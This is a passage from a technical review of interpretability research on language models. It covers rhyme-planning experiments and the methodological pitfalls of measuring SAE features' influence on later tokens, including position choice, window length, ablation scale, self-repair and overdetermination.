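Steering at the last word worked in every model, and most models produced the target rhyme about as often as they rhymed correctly without steering. Steering at the newline had a large effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 2 9B, one SAE feature is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the newline after a first line that ends in one. It is not active on the newline after the second line, where no rhyme is due. For a couplet whose first line ended in "weep", the researchers added this feature's direction at the newline and subtracted the direction of a feature for words like "deep". The second line then ended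 in a word that rhymed with "night" in 832 of 1,000 attempts.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared reading the rhyme with changing it in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They first trained linear probes on activations at various positions to predict the second line's rhyming word. In the largest model of each family, probes did clearly better at the newline than at the first word of the second line. For Gemma 3, this advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. The rhyming word came about eight tokens after the newline on average, but on ordinary text, probes for a token eight steps ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

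Then they used activation patching, which replaces a vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another. The other run had a first line with a different ending, such as "fear" instead of "fright". They used five pairs of lines, with 20 completions of each. The table shows how often the model switched to the other line's rhyme when they replaced the vectors in all layers at one token:

| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
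|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B responded to patching the newline. Replacing the vector in one layer was nearly as effective there, peaking at 63% at layer 33, though with five pairs of lines the uncertainty runs from 48% to 78%. Around layer 30, patching the last word stopped working and patching the newline started to work, as expected if attention had just copied the rhyme from the word to the newline. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. Replacing only what those heads carried from the last word produced the other rhyme 57% of the time.

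In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the newline contains information about the coming rhyme, but that information has almost no effect on the rhyme. Perhaps attention at the newline collects information from the last word for some other purpose, or only because of circuit sharing.

### Do the two studies disagree?

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" that is present from 1 billion parameters upward, while Ma and Rui conclude that only one of their models forms a causally active planning site at the newline. The difference between steering and patching doesn't explain why these conclusions differ. When Ma and Rui repeated their test with steering on the largest model of each family, they again found an effect at the newline only in Gemma 3 27B. The two studies agree about the newline in the families that both tested. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2 9B, the other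 model with a strong effect there.

The disagreement is about what counts as a plan. Maar and colleagues count an effect at the last word of the first line as evidence of forward planning because it changes a word the model writes much later. But that last word sets the rhyme, so steering there, especially in the early layers where it works best, may be equivalent to giving the model a line with a different ending. The model could then attend to that ending when it needs a rhyme. An effect at the newline is better evidence of preparation, since the newline has no sound of its own and the model must have moved information about the rhyme there.

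Maar and colleagues have separate evidence that the models prepare for the rhyme as they write the line. They deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had each model fill in that word. In all 23 models, the new word fit the original rhyme more often than expected by chance. Hanna and Ameisen found no such preparation in Qwen-3, but they used a different standard, and the earlier words in a line can make a rhyme somewhat more likely without determining it.

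In another experiment, Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens in Gemma 3 27B from attending to the newline, to the last word, or to both. The model rhymed badly when they blocked both, but still did well when they blocked either one alone. So inserting a new rhyme at the newline can change the outcome even though the model can rhyme without the newline. Qwen3 and Llama may be able to use the rhyme at the newline but normally rely on the last word, which patching the newline leaves intact. Blocking attention to the last word in those models would show whether they can still rhyme.

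### What the evidence says about a feature's role

Reading a future token from activations shows only that the information is available at that position, not that it has a function in any relevant sense. Failing to read one doesn't rule out a function either, as the first random bit illustrates. The plural feature on "dogs" is a more ordinary example. It doesn't indicate which verb will come or how many tokens away it will be, so it may contribute little to a map that predicts the fifth token ahead. Yet changing the feature strongly shifts the prediction at "sees".

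Steering and patching show that later computation responds to a direction at a particular position. However, the model may respond to a direction it doesn't normally use, particularly when researchers add a stronger vector than the model would produce itself. Ma and Rui acknowledge this about their own result and suggest further tests of whether the model normally uses the rhyme information at the newline. Ablation only removes a feature, so a substantial effect on later predictions is evidence that the model was using the feature in that text, which no probe can provide.

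A feature can also represent one token and influence an earlier one. In Qwen-3, Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" that were active at the end of "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should continue with "an accountant", and switching the features off made the correct "an" less likely. These features represent a word two tokens ahead but influence the next token, so their Q could be low even though they are among the clearest examples of a model preparing for a future word.

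## How the choice of position, window and scale changes the result

The rhyme experiments gave different results depending on whether the researchers intervened at the last word of the first line or at the newline. Ablating an SAE feature involves a similar choice of position, because a feature can be active at hundreds of tokens and the researcher has to pick one or a few. The researcher also has to decide how many later tokens to count, whether to correct for the size of the ablation, how to measure the change, and whether to keep the text fixed. Any of these decisions can change which of two features looks more influential.

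### The token where a feature is strongest

Most researchers measure a feature at the token where it is most active, as Rofin and colleagues did for Q. But this token depends on the SAE, as Noël (2026) points out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*. Two SAEs can contain nearly the same feature but give it slightly different strengths, so its maximum falls on different tokens. If the feature then seems more important in one SAE than in the other, the difference may come from the tokens rather than the SAEs.

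To find out how much this matters, Noël trained six SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and six on the same layer of Gemma 3 1B. Each set started from the same random weights, so that a given entry stood for the same feature in all six SAEs. Within a set, the SAEs differed only in training choices such as the learning rate, the order of the text or the number of features active at once. Noël then subtracted features' contributions from the residual stream, one feature at a time, and measured the resulting KL divergence in the immediate next-token prediction.

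On 384 sequences of text, a feature's maximum fell on the same token in two SAEs for only 13.9% of features in Gemma 2 and 11.3% in Gemma 3. Picking at random among the tokens where the feature is active would have given 3.5% in Gemma 2. With 16 times as much text, agreement fell from 18.1% to 10.0% in Gemma 2 and from 13.6% to 9.4% in Gemma 3, because there were more tokens to choose from.

Noël then divided the variance in the measured effects into components. One component is large when particular features have stronger effects in one SAE than in another, beyond any overall difference between the SAEs. Readers would normally take a large share as a sign that which features matter depends on the SAE. The table shows this component's share of the variance with each SAE measured at its own strongest positions and with all six measured at the same positions.

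| Model | Features | Own positions | Shared positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 93 | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 53 | 11.9% | 2.4% |

So most of the apparent disagreement came from measuring at different tokens. (Here 0.0% means too small to distinguish from zero.) The rule for choosing shared positions may have lowered the share, since it favored tokens where all six SAEs gave the feature a fairly high strength. Under a second rule without this preference, the share was still 0.0% in Gemma 2 but rose to 6.3% in Gemma 3.

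An earlier version of the paper included only measurements at each SAE's own positions and concluded that causal importance is not a property of the feature at all. Noël withdrew that conclusion after the comparison with shared positions.

The position of a feature's maximum also varies between the SAEs that other researchers use. Noël matched features across six Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B by the similarity of their decoder directions. Depending on the pair of SAEs, between 30% and 48% of the matched features had their maximum on the same token. Even among features with almost identical directions, the figure reached only 60.2%.

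Position also matters within a single SAE. When Noël measured each feature at its six strongest positions, differences between those positions made up 67.4% of the variance. Differences between features made up 16.9%, differences between SAEs 3.2%, and the combination of feature and SAE 12.5%. Each position has its own preceding text, so the 67.4% includes the effect of context. The token's place in the sequence and the feature's activation there explained almost none of that 67.4%.

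A researcher can use these shares to estimate how many positions to measure for each feature. Within one SAE, the lasting differences between features amount to 16.9 + 12.5 = 29.4, against 67.4 for position. If each feature is measured at one position, about 30% of the variation reflects lasting differences. Averaging over six independent positions would raise this to about 72%. But the shares come from the smallest body of text, 96 sequences, and Noël warns that several effects found at that size disappeared with four times as much text.

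The study is also limited to two models from the Gemma family. Noël trained the SAEs on 12 million tokens, compared with billions for Gemma Scope. The shared-position results cover only the tested features that were active at a common token in all six SAEs, which were 55% in Gemma 2 and 35% in Gemma 3. Noël can't repeat the variance test on released SAEs because those SAEs don't share starting weights.

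The choice of tokens matters less for Q when the features being compared come from the one SAE that Rofin and colleagues used, and averaging over several texts also helps. But a different SAE for the same layer could give nearly the same feature a different Q just because it selects different tokens.

A fixed position, such as the last token of a prompt, isn't a good general choice because a feature may not be active there. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports 548 cases in which zeroing a feature had a noticeable effect, and in 213 of them the feature was never active at the final position. Researchers should also leave out the special token at the start of a text, where activations are unusually large. Including it lowered one Gemma Scope SAE's score for reproducing the model's activations from 0.863 to −3.5, where a perfect score is 1.

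### How depth changes the effect on later tokens

Noël's variance figures all concern the immediate prediction. In a separate experiment, Noël compared features' effects on the prediction made three tokens later with their immediate effects, using 300 features at each of four layers. The last column gives the median later effect divided by the median immediate effect.

| Layer of the SAE | Layers remaining | Later effect ÷ immediate effect |
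|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.384 |
| 12 | 13 | 0.360 |
| 19 | 6 | 0.078 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.021 |

The ratio falls by a factor of 18, probably because a feature in a late layer has few attention steps left through which to affect other positions. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* when they deleted features that respond to a single word. Deletions in early layers disrupted the layers that followed, while those in late layers changed the output directly.

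Still, Noël's more specific predictions failed. The ratio did not follow a power law in the number of remaining layers, and it missed the thresholds Noël had set in advance for the first and last rows. Only the order of the four values matched the prediction, and a match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The layers also contain different features, so the table doesn't show the influence of any one feature fading.

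A Q of 0.5 can't mean the same thing at every layer. It might be low for a feature at layer 5 and unusually high for one at layer 24. Rofin and colleagues measured Q only at layer 15, so their values can be compared with one another but not with values from other layers.

### The size of the ablation

Ablating a strong feature changes the residual stream more than ablating a weak one. In Noël's data, the median length of the removed vector was 3.60 for the rarest tenth of features and 14.76 for the most common tenth. Rare features could therefore seem unimportant just because ablating them removed a shorter vector.

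Noël shows that correcting for the length of the removed vector can reverse a result. Noël compared the rarest tenth of features in a trained SAE with features of similar frequency in an SAE with random weights, and took the median of all the ratios between a trained feature's effect and a random one's. With plain KL divergence, the median was 0.683, so the trained features seemed to matter less than the random ones. After Noël divided each divergence by the length of the removed vector, the median was 1.687, and the trained features seemed to matter more. The 95% confidence intervals (0.459 to 0.961 and 1.171 to 2.498) both exclude 1, so each result would have looked reliable by itself.

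Dividing by the length isn't obviously the right correction, though. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the length, which suggests dividing by the square. Two invented features show what difference this makes:

| Feature | Length removed | KL divergence | Divided by length | Divided by length squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| H | 8 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.005 |

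Feature H has eight times, twice or half the effect of feature G, depending on whether and how we correct for scale. Both corrections may fail for large changes. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), researchers gradually replaced one activation with another, and the KL divergence rose in roughly a single step, only after they had replaced more than 40% of the original.

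The effect of changing an activation depends on the direction of the change as well as its length. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) reports that changes that subtract part of the original activation affect the output more, on average, than changes that don't. An ablation always subtracts something the model computed, so a random vector of equal length is too weak a baseline.

Noël recommends reporting the effect per unit of length. This is a good way to compare how sensitive a model is to different directions, but it doesn't measure how much the model's output depends on a feature. The strength a model gives a feature is part of how the model uses it, and dividing by the length removes that part. The uncorrected effect, reported alongside the length, is therefore more relevant to functional importance. For steering, where the researcher chooses the strength, *U-Space*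 (2026) sets it as a fraction of the length of the model's own activation, so that one setting is comparable across positions, layers and models.

Q largely avoids this problem because both of its parts come from the same ablation, so the length cancels if both grow with its square. The length still affects Q if one prediction has already changed abruptly and the others have not.

### KL divergence or a changed word

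A researcher can count how often an ablation changes the most likely token instead of measuring KL divergence. The earlier ablation, which lowered the probability of "are" from 0.9 to 0.6, would not be counted because "are" was still the most likely token, even though the KL divergence was 0.23. An ablation that swapped probabilities of 0.51 for "are" and 0.49 for "is" would be counted, with a KL divergence of only 0.0008.

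Noël compared several such measures on the same ablations and found that they depend to different degrees on how directly a feature acts on the vocabulary. Since the model scores the final residual stream against a vector for each token, a feature can change the prediction without any further computation if its direction raises some tokens' scores more than others'. Noël measures this as

$$\sqrt{d^{\top} C\, d}$$

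where $d$ is the feature's direction and $C$ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. The result is the spread of the feature's direct contributions to the scores. A feature that raised every score equally would get zero, since equal increases leave the probabilities unchanged. These are the rank correlations between this vocabulary alignment and each measure of effect, for 1,500 features at layer 12:

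| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| KL divergence per unit of length | 0.328 |
| KL divergence | 0.295 |
| Change in the top token's probability, ignoring its sign | 0.232 |
| Whether the top token changed | 0.100 |

One explanation is that KL divergence keeps growing as a feature's effect on the vocabulary gets stronger, while a change in the top token counts only once, regardless of the effect's strength. Another is that ablation changed the top token in only 1.7% to 11.0% of cases, and rare events tend to produce weak correlations. Noël can't separate the two explanations and recommends reporting both kinds of measure.

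Vocabulary alignment isn't necessarily a distortion. The most influential feature Noël found promotes the letter "k" and has 12 times the effect of the next most influential one, but such features are very rare. Most of the highly aligned features in an ordinary sample respond to meaningful words, and their function may be to promote those words.

Vocabulary alignment might also lower Q, since an aligned feature acts directly on the prediction at its own position but reaches later positions only through attention. Noël didn't test this explanation, and it is less certain because the correlation was 0.349 in the two earlier layers and 0.088 in the two later ones. If the direct route were responsible, the correlation should be strongest in late layers.

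Neither KL divergence nor a count of changed words shows whether the model got better or worse. In 46% of Noël's measurements, the ablation raised the probability of the model's original top choice. For a specific task, researchers often use the logit difference instead, which is the right answer's score minus a wrong answer's score. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends KL divergence for comparing whole outputs but puts most trust in the logit difference when task measures disagree. The logit difference can also reveal changes that a count misses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes that an intervention may halve the logit difference while flipping almost no predictions. For example, if the difference between "are" and "is" falls from 4 to 2, "are" goes from 98% to 88% of their combined probability and remains the top choice.

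### A window that ends too early

Rofin and colleagues count the ten tokens after a feature's strongest position. If that position is "dogs", the window includes the verb "are" in "The dogs that the woman sees are", but misses it in "The dogs that the woman who lives next door to my brother sees are", where "are" is the twelfth token after "dogs".

Suppose the ablation has the same effects as in the shorter sentence. The immediate influence is 0.05. The predictions at "woman" and "who", where a singular verb could follow, change by 0.03 each, and the other seven predictions in the window change by 0.001 each. The later-token influence is then 0.067, and Q is about 1.3. Extending the window by two tokens adds 0.03 at "brother" and 0.23 at "sees", which raises the later-token influence to 0.327 and Q to about 6.5.

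The short window misses most of the influence and gives the wrong impression of the feature. Nearly all the influence inside it is interference with verbs that have a different subject, while the agreement between "dogs" and "are" falls outside. A longer relative clause doesn't make the plural feature less necessary. In the agreement circuit in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), attention retrieves the subject's number at the last token of the relative clause, so the feature has its main effect where the clause ends, however long it is.

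No single window length suits every feature. As a rough guide to the average, Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, put the same text after two different prompts and measured how far apart the model's activations remained. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly as

$$t^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.55\text{ to }0.7$$

where $t$ is the distance from the prompt. If KL divergence grows with the square of this difference, it shrinks as $t^{-1.1}$ to $t^{-1.4}$. The first ten tokens would then contain between a quarter and two thirds of the total influence over an endless text. Xiang studied prompts and not single features, so the true share for a given feature could be very different, but there is no reason to assume that ten tokens capture most of it.

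A longer window also has drawbacks. It includes many tiny divergences, and Q grows just because its numerator has more terms. Researchers can avoid choosing one length by reporting the divergence at each distance. If they know in advance where the feature will be used, such as at a later verb, they can measure its effect there directly.

### Fixed text and generated text

Later-token influence in a fixed text leaves out any effect an ablation has by changing the words the model writes. If ablating the plural feature on "dogs" makes the model write "is" after "sees", the rest of the sentence will probably be singular too, even if no later position reads from "dogs" again. Xiang used the same text after both prompts because a difference in the activations might otherwise only reflect different words.

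The number of tokens that change in generated text is a poor measure of importance, because even rounding differences, which have no function in the model, can change most of them. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) describes a test that varied only whether the computer processed a prompt alone or in a batch of 32, which slightly alters how it rounds numbers. With 16-bit arithmetic, this changed a word within 4 to 14 steps for all three selected prompts, and 91 to 119 of the 128 tokens ended up different.

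A better method is to generate many continuations and compare their outcomes. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) restarted generation at each token of GPT-3.5's responses, using both the original token and its likely alternatives. In many responses, a single token sharply changed the distribution of final answers. Some of these tokens were only spaces or punctuation marks. In one case, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the 34th token, after which nearly every continuation named Mia Sara.

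Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, applied the idea to mathematics problems. They generated 64 continuations after every token of a solution and recorded the share $\hat p_t$ that reached the right answer. A token counts as a "cliff" if

$$\hat p_{t-1} - \hat p_t > 0.1 + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE}_t$$

where $\mathrm{SE}_t$ is the standard error of the difference. Around a success rate of one half, the drop has to exceed about 0.24, which keeps most random variation from counting. In one solution, the cliff was an extra 7 in the factorization of 1,092.

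To test whether these tokens matter, Ko and colleagues restarted failed solutions just before or just after the first cliff. On one set of school-level problems, Llama 3.1 8B then got the right answer 60% of the time without the cliff token and 23% with it. Still, 32.4% of all solutions with a cliff ended correctly, sometimes because the model corrected a mistake.

Researchers can study features in the same way by generating continuations with and without an intervention. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) does this with steering at one token. It measures how much steering changes the probability that the model starts to backtrack at the next token, and whether the model finishes reasoning within the next 128 tokens.

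*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives an example of an effect that measurements on a fixed text would miss. Weakening a direction that favors common tokens in Llama 3.2 3B replaced a comma after "There are 4 friends" with the word "invited". The new solution included the birthday host, whom the original had left out, and reached the right answer. Measurements on the original text would count the stronger preference for "invited" as immediate influence but would miss the corrected solution. This was one of three hand-picked cases, so it shows only that such effects occur.

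Influence in generated text combines the effect through attention with the effect of changed words, and a further test can help separate the two. Maar and colleagues had models fill in a line's last word without seeing the opening line. They then repeated this test on lines that models had written while steered towards a new rhyme. The models produced the new rhyme about as often as they recovered the original one from unsteered lines. Steering had therefore changed the earlier words enough that they accounted for some of the effect.

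Comparing outcomes shows more about what a feature contributes when a model writes than measuring its influence on later tokens in a fixed text, but it takes far more computation. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 hours on a high-end graphics processor to analyze tokens already in the text of 1,610 solutions, or about two and a half hours per solution. Repeating this for thousands of features is rarely practical, so it makes sense to use fixed text for a first search.

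### What to report with an influence number

Noël checked five papers that ablate single features and found that four don't state the position of the measurement, while the fifth uses one hand-picked token. The researchers may have controlled for position without saying so, but readers can't tell. A number for later-token influence should come with:

- the model, the layer and the SAE, and the result for another reasonable SAE if there is one
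- the rule for choosing positions, how many there were for each feature, and whether they included special tokens
- the length of the removed vector, and the effect before any division by it
- the measure of change, preferably with the share of cases in which the top token changed
- the immediate influence and the influence at each later distance, as well as their sum or ratio
- whether the text was fixed or generated, and for generated text, the outcome and the number of continuations

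## When an important feature shows little influence

A researcher can report all of this carefully and still get a value near zero for a feature the model depends on. In the simplest case, the ablation removes one copy of some information and leaves the other copies in place.

### Copies at other positions

Many features stay active over a stretch of text. A feature for French, for example, may be active on every word of a French quotation. Suppose such a feature has a strength of 1 at each of five tokens, and a later attention head gives each of those tokens a weight of 0.2. The head then passes on a total of 1, and ablating the feature at one token lowers that total to 0.8. If KL divergence grows with the square of the change, this produces only 0.2², or 4%, of the divergence from ablating the feature at all five tokens. Ablating the feature at each token separately and adding up the five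 divergences gives only 20% of that divergence.

The loss can also disappear completely. A head's weights always add up to 1, and they may depend on the feature. If the head gives weight only to tokens where the feature is active, the ablated token's weight falls to zero and the other four rise to 0.25 each. The total is still 1, so no later prediction changes. Ablating the feature at one token doesn't change the other copies because they are in the same layer, and the ablation can only affect higher layers at later positions.

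Gemma 3 27B showed this kind of redundancy in Maar and colleagues' rhyming experiments. Either the newline or the last word of the first line was enough for it to rhyme.

*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured how long SAE features stay active by counting the consecutive tokens in each active stretch and averaging the counts for each feature. In five open models, features in deeper layers typically stayed active longer, although the trend flattened near the end of the network. Cagnetta and Acevedo then took long stretches from the most persistent features and removed a feature's direction from every token in the stretch except the last. They measured how much this reduced the similarity (the average dot product) between the activations in the stretch and the activation at its last token.

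| What they removed | Reduction in similarity |
|---|---|
| One persistent feature | 3.0% to 13.3% |
| The same feature and two others active alongside it | 4.4% to 24.3% |
| A feature active at the start but not throughout | 0% to 0.7% |
| All active features | 43.7% to 68.3% |

The ranges cover the five models and two collections of text. So a single persistent feature can account for a noticeable part of what neighboring activations have in common, and ablating it at one token leaves most of that part intact. But this experiment didn't measure predictions. It also used the deepest layer with a public SAE in each model, where few attention steps remain to carry anything to later positions. The result for the feature that wasn't active throughout was almost guaranteed, because removing a feature changes little where it is inactive.

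Positions overlap in much more than single features. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2026) found that, in two open models, a combination of the activations at the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. For comparison, 500 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream would account for about 12%.

The remedy is to ablate the feature throughout its active stretch and measure the predictions after the stretch ends. Q can't be used in its original form here, because a prediction inside the stretch is the immediate prediction for one ablated token and a future prediction for the ablated tokens before it. Comparing the full ablation with a single-token ablation can also help show how a head uses the copies. If the head simply averages five copies, ablating all five should have about 25 times the effect on KL divergence of ablating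 one. A much larger factor would suggest that the head shifts its weight to the surviving copies when only one is ablated.

### Self-repair

Later parts of a model can also make up for a component that a researcher has removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) studied this self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, using factual prompts, such as ones about which sport someone plays. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's top token. The total effect is how much that score falls when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt.

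The total effect was smaller for most layers and prompts, even though the swap also disrupts everything that depends on the layer. In one example, after the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the top token's score more than before. Some late MLPs, which normally push that score down, pushed it down less. Such compensation was usually incomplete.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens for the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but the amount varied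 greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes raised the correct token's score.

Part of the repair happens because the model divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to its length before scoring the tokens. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. For one head in a small Pythia model, the divisor fell on 91% of the tokens they examined when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. Ablating an SAE feature also sets its activation to zero, so it may be especially prone to this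 kind of repair.

Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components contribute. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score, and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Removing the head also removes the cancellation, so the score falls by only 0.3. That correctly measures how much the output depends on the head, since the head's full contribution never reached the output, but it greatly understates what the head itself does.

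### Counterweights

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this kind of cancellation explains self-repair in general. They asked four open models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of only removing this signal, the researchers varied its strength $\lambda$. At 1 the neurons have their normal values, at 0 they don't distinguish true from false, and at −1 they have their values from the opposite statement. Within this range, the contribution of a later neuron or direction $r$ to the correct answer roughly follows a straight line:

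$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is −0.2 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.8. The neuron contributes −1 in a normal run and −0.2 when the signal is gone. The answer recovers by 0.8 because the neuron no longer opposes the signal, though this can look like a repair. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative $\gamma_r$ a counterweight. Of the 81 directions they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

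Rushing and Nanda had doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, and this evidence doesn't settle the matter. It comes mostly from one task and one answer position, and the tested directions were associated with words such as "true" and "wrong". The two studies also seem to disagree about normalization, which explains at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked. But both figures could be right for the interventions used. Ahmad and colleagues swapped in values from the opposite statement, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, while zeroing a component usually does.

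Layers can partly cancel each other even when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Gemma, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction.

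A strongly active feature may therefore have little influence because the next layer was about to remove most of it. In that case, the low influence accurately reflects the feature's importance, and the strong activation is misleading. Patrawala and colleagues found this pattern mainly in the first two thirds of each network, which would include layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, where Rofin and colleagues measured Q.

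### How repair changes Q

Repair can affect immediate and later predictions differently. If it happens in the last layers at the ablated position, it can restore the immediate prediction, but it comes too late to change what most attention heads at later positions read. Repair at a later position, for instance by a head that finds the same information elsewhere, can't affect the immediate prediction.

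Suppose an ablation would produce an immediate influence of 0.4 and a later-token influence of 0.4 if there were no repair. Repair that undoes half of the change in the scores reduces the divergence to about a quarter:

| Predictions that are half repaired | Immediate influence | Later-token influence | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Immediate only | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Later only | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
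| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

A feature could thus look pre-cached or direct only because of where the repair happens. Equal repair leaves Q unchanged but hides three quarters of the total influence. For a weaker feature, that could bring the total below the 0.05 threshold that Rofin and colleagues used, which would exclude the feature from their analysis.

The final normalization acts separately at each position, so at the ablated token it should mostly affect the immediate prediction. It won't necessarily lower the KL divergence. Amplifying all the remaining scores can restore the correct token's score, but it can also make the whole distribution more confident, which also contributes to the KL divergence. The self-repair studies measure single next-token predictions, so they don't show how repair is divided between immediate and later predictions in Gemma.

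Freezing later components at their original outputs during an ablation can show whether they compensate for what was removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Conditional Co-Ablation* with the GPT-2 circuit that completes a sentence with the right name. Removing the three heads that normally supply the name reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight known backup heads increased their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing these eight at their original outputs reduced the lead by a further 0.57.

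The backups were already contributing before the ablation, and their response grew as Gong and colleagues removed more of the main heads. Both facts fit the counterweight account, in which the response is graded, better than an account in which the backups turn on only after a failure.

An ordinary ablation measures how well the model performs without a feature, whereas freezing everything downstream except the path under study measures what the feature contributed along that path in the original run. To study influence on later tokens, a researcher could freeze the components downstream of the ablation, one position at a time, and see which predictions change.

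### Information that the passage never needs

An important feature can show little influence because the test passage never uses it. In the artificial task of Wu and colleagues, when each answer has a 1% chance of needing the stored sines, about 9.6% of the sines are ever used. A researcher who ablated one stored value in each of ten independent texts would have about a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of missing every use. The measured influence would then be close to zero, even though models do badly at the task without stored values.

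Facts in ordinary text often work the same way. If a story mentions that Maria grew up in Lisbon, the model may need this only if someone later asks where she comes from. The order of a function's arguments matters on the lines that call the function, which may be far away or may not exist. Rofin and colleagues chose texts in which a feature is strongly active, which ensures that the information is present, but the text that follows may not use it.

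The number of texts needed rises quickly as uses become rarer:

| Share of texts that use the feature | Chance that ten texts contain no use | Texts needed for a 95% chance of at least one use |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | 37% | 30 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

Even with enough texts, an average can hide a feature's large effect on a few of them. A feature that causes a divergence of 0.5 in 1% of texts and none in the rest has the same average influence as one that causes 0.005 in every text. The model may depend heavily on the first feature in those few texts, while the second barely matters in any text. Reporting the largest effects and how often they occur would distinguish the two features.

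Writing texts that need the information is usually more efficient. A researcher could add "Where did Maria grow up?" to the story, ablate the feature at "Lisbon" and measure the change in the answer. A second version could ask about Maria's job instead. If the ablation damages only the first answer, the feature matters when a question calls for that information. The question has to fall within the measured window, and the researcher has to guess what the feature is for, which is harder when its description is vague. The result also doesn't show how often such questions arise, so a researcher who wants the average effect over ordinary text still has to measure it separately.

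### Two sufficient causes

An ablation can also miss a feature that the model uses on a passage, even when no later component makes up for its loss. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains why with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. So if a cause is something without which the effect wouldn't have happened, neither rock caused the bottle to break. Ablating one component at a time applies the same test to a model, so it can miss two components that are each enough to produce the same effect.

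Philosophers call this overdetermination. It could occur in a model when two features feed into a neuron whose output levels off. Suppose the neuron's output is the sum of its inputs, up to a maximum of 1, and each feature supplies 1. Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, while removing both reduces it to 0.

Sentences often carry the same information in more than one place. In "These dogs that the woman sees are", both "These" and "dogs" mark the subject as plural. If the model can get the number from either word, ablating the plural feature on "dogs" may hardly affect the prediction of "are", even if the same ablation has a large effect when the sentence begins with "The". Similarly, if an SAE has two near-duplicate features active on the same token, ablating only one of them could have little effect.

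Mueller distinguishes overdetermination from preemption. In preemption, Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she had missed. Backup heads are the usual example of preemption in language models. Preemption is easier to detect because a researcher can find the first cause, remove it and look for components that become more important. With exact overdetermination, neither cause stands out at the start.

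Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several components often contribute to the same output, but their effects usually add up, so ablating any one of them still has a measurable effect. It may therefore be rare for an important feature to show no influence at all. Partial redundancy, which makes a feature's influence look smaller than it is, seems much more common.

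### Ablating features together

The natural reply to Mueller's argument is to ablate both features at once. If $e$ is the drop in a token's score, the interaction between features $a$ and $b$ is

$$I_{ab} = e_{ab} - e_a - e_b$$

This interaction is zero for two features that act independently on the score. In the example of the neuron that levels off, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Gong and colleagues found a large interaction in GPT-2, where removing the three main heads together with their backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

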